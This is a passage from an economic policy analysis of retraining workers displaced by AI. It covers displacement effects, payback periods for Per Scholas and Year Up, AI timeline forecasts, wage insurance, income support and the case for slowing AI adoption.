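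A randomized trial would show that 70 percent of trained workers had jobs, compared with 43 percent of untrained workers, a gain of 27 percentage points, even though the town still had 100 people in work. Training would raise total employment if employers could not otherwise have filled some of the vacancies. For example, if 20 of the 100 jobs would have stayed empty for lack of skilled applicants, the programme could have put up to 20 more people in work.

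Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found this displacement effect, mainly where jobs were scarce, in the French experiment that Katz and colleagues describe. They randomly varied how many young jobseekers in each area got help finding work, then compared people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. The programme offered job-search help, so it may have displaced more people than a course that teaches a skill in short supply would.

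More instructors and course places shorten the queue, but they also send more people to compete for the same vacancies, so competition for jobs needs a different response. If trainees displace other jobseekers, the estimate of 800 to 1,150 more people in work for $500 million is too high. RAISE US could check for this by offering places to different shares of jobseekers in different Maryland counties, for instance, and following the people who were not offered one.

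### How long the skills stay useful

At the average cost and gain, a training place takes 13 years to pay for itself. If AI makes the skill worthless after five years, the trainee gains only $5,000. Better programmes depend much less on gains many years away. The next table uses the costs and gains from the Per Scholas and Year Up trials, with the extra pay held constant until it stops.

| | Cost per person | Extra earnings a year | Net gain if they last 3 years | Net gain if they last 10 years |
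|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average place | $13,000 | $1,000 | −$10,000 | −$3,000 |
| Per Scholas | $4,459 | $4,877 | +$10,172 | +$44,311 |
| Year Up | $28,290 | $8,251 | −$3,537 | +$54,220 |

The Per Scholas figure is the extra cost over the services the control group used, and the Year Up figure includes the share that employers pay. None of the figures includes the pay people gave up while training. The Ohio students earned less than similar workers for about two years after enrolling, so they would have been worse off if their new skills had lost their value in the third year.

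One forecast of how soon AI might overtake newly learned skills is the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, someone who starts a one-year data science course in January 2027 could finish around the time AI surpasses the instructors.

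A skill can keep its value in the labour market after AI can match it, because firms take time to reorganise and the law requires a licensed person for some work. Ramírez and colleagues, for example, describe a change spread over a decade. An early job can also be worth more than the skill that got someone hired. The gains from the most successful sector programmes lasted after people left their first jobs.

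A government can choose what to fund without knowing which forecast is right. If it thinks the extra pay is equally likely to last three years or ten, Per Scholas and Year Up each have an expected net gain of more than $25,000 per person, while the average training place has an expected loss of $6,500. The faster it expects AI to advance, the more it should favour courses that pay back quickly over long degrees for one narrow occupation.

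### Expanding training, supporting incomes or slowing adoption

Expanding the best training programmes can help more people and shorten the wait for everyone else. In Levy Yeyati's model, the faster transition needs a productivity gain of 7.2 percent to be justified, and doubling training capacity lowers that threshold to 3.4 percent. The benefit depends on successfully copying programmes such as Per Scholas, which local agencies have rarely managed, and on employers having jobs to fill. Where both conditions hold, expansion is the easiest policy to defend.

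Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. Suppose a claims clerk who earned $60,000 takes a job at $44,000. Insurance that covered half of the difference for two years would pay her $8,000 a year, or $16,000 in total. At that cost per person, $500 million would cover about 31,000 people, somewhat fewer than it would train at the average cost of training.

Unlike a course, wage insurance needs no instructors and could start quickly. It also rewards people for going back to work, which would shorten the queue for retraining. RAISE US hopes to offer it to workers who might otherwise leave the workforce, according to The Decoder. But wage insurance gives nothing to people who can't find a job or to graduates who have no previous wage to insure. Some payments would also go to people who would have taken the lower-paid job anyway, and a randomized trial could show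 how many. The Ray Marshall Center (2017), at the University of Texas, designed such a trial for the US Department of Labor and judged that it could produce clear results.

Income support can stop unemployed people from giving up looking for work. Levy Yeyati uses research on long-term unemployed Americans in 2007–11, about 9.3 percent of whom left the labour force each month. Ten more weeks of unemployment benefits lowered that rate by about half a percentage point. Related research found little effect on how fast people found jobs. Longer benefits would therefore keep more people in the labour force without getting them into work any faster, so they work best alongside more training places or more jobs.

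RAISE US also plans to test *short-time compensation*, which makes up part of the pay that workers lose when their employer cuts hours instead of jobs. This keeps some people out of the queue, at least for a while. It suits a temporary fall in demand better than a job that AI has permanently taken over, unless employees use the free hours to train for another role.

If the problem is a lack of jobs, none of these measures solves it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments, partly because workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. Public jobs would give retrained people work, but they cost money every year, and a former software developer may not want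 to become a carer.

The remaining option is to slow adoption. A firm that replaces a worker has little reason to consider how this delays others in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs those people the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. If the firm waited five years, the cost would fall to 0.46 years, mostly because the queue would be shorter. Some firms would therefore automate at the peak even when waiting would be better for society. A tax on displacement during the peak could change their decision. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed capacity.

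Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Levy Yeyati compares the break-even gain of 7.2 percent with OECD scenarios in which AI raises productivity by about 4 or 9 percent over ten years. Only the higher figure would justify the faster transition. With twice the retraining capacity, the lower figure would also be enough, so a country that expands retraining early has less reason to slow AI adoption.

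The 2024 OECD scenarios may be too low for today's AI, but more capable AI could also displace more people. If it took over 45 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the break-even gain would rise to 9.9 percent.

The 7.2 percent threshold also depends on a judgement about fairness, since a dollar lost by a displaced clerk counts the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder. The free time of people who stop working is valued at 58 percent of the earnings they give up. If that time had no value, the threshold would be 12 percent, which neither OECD scenario reaches. Someone who cares more about the clerk's losses than the shareholder's gains would set it even higher.
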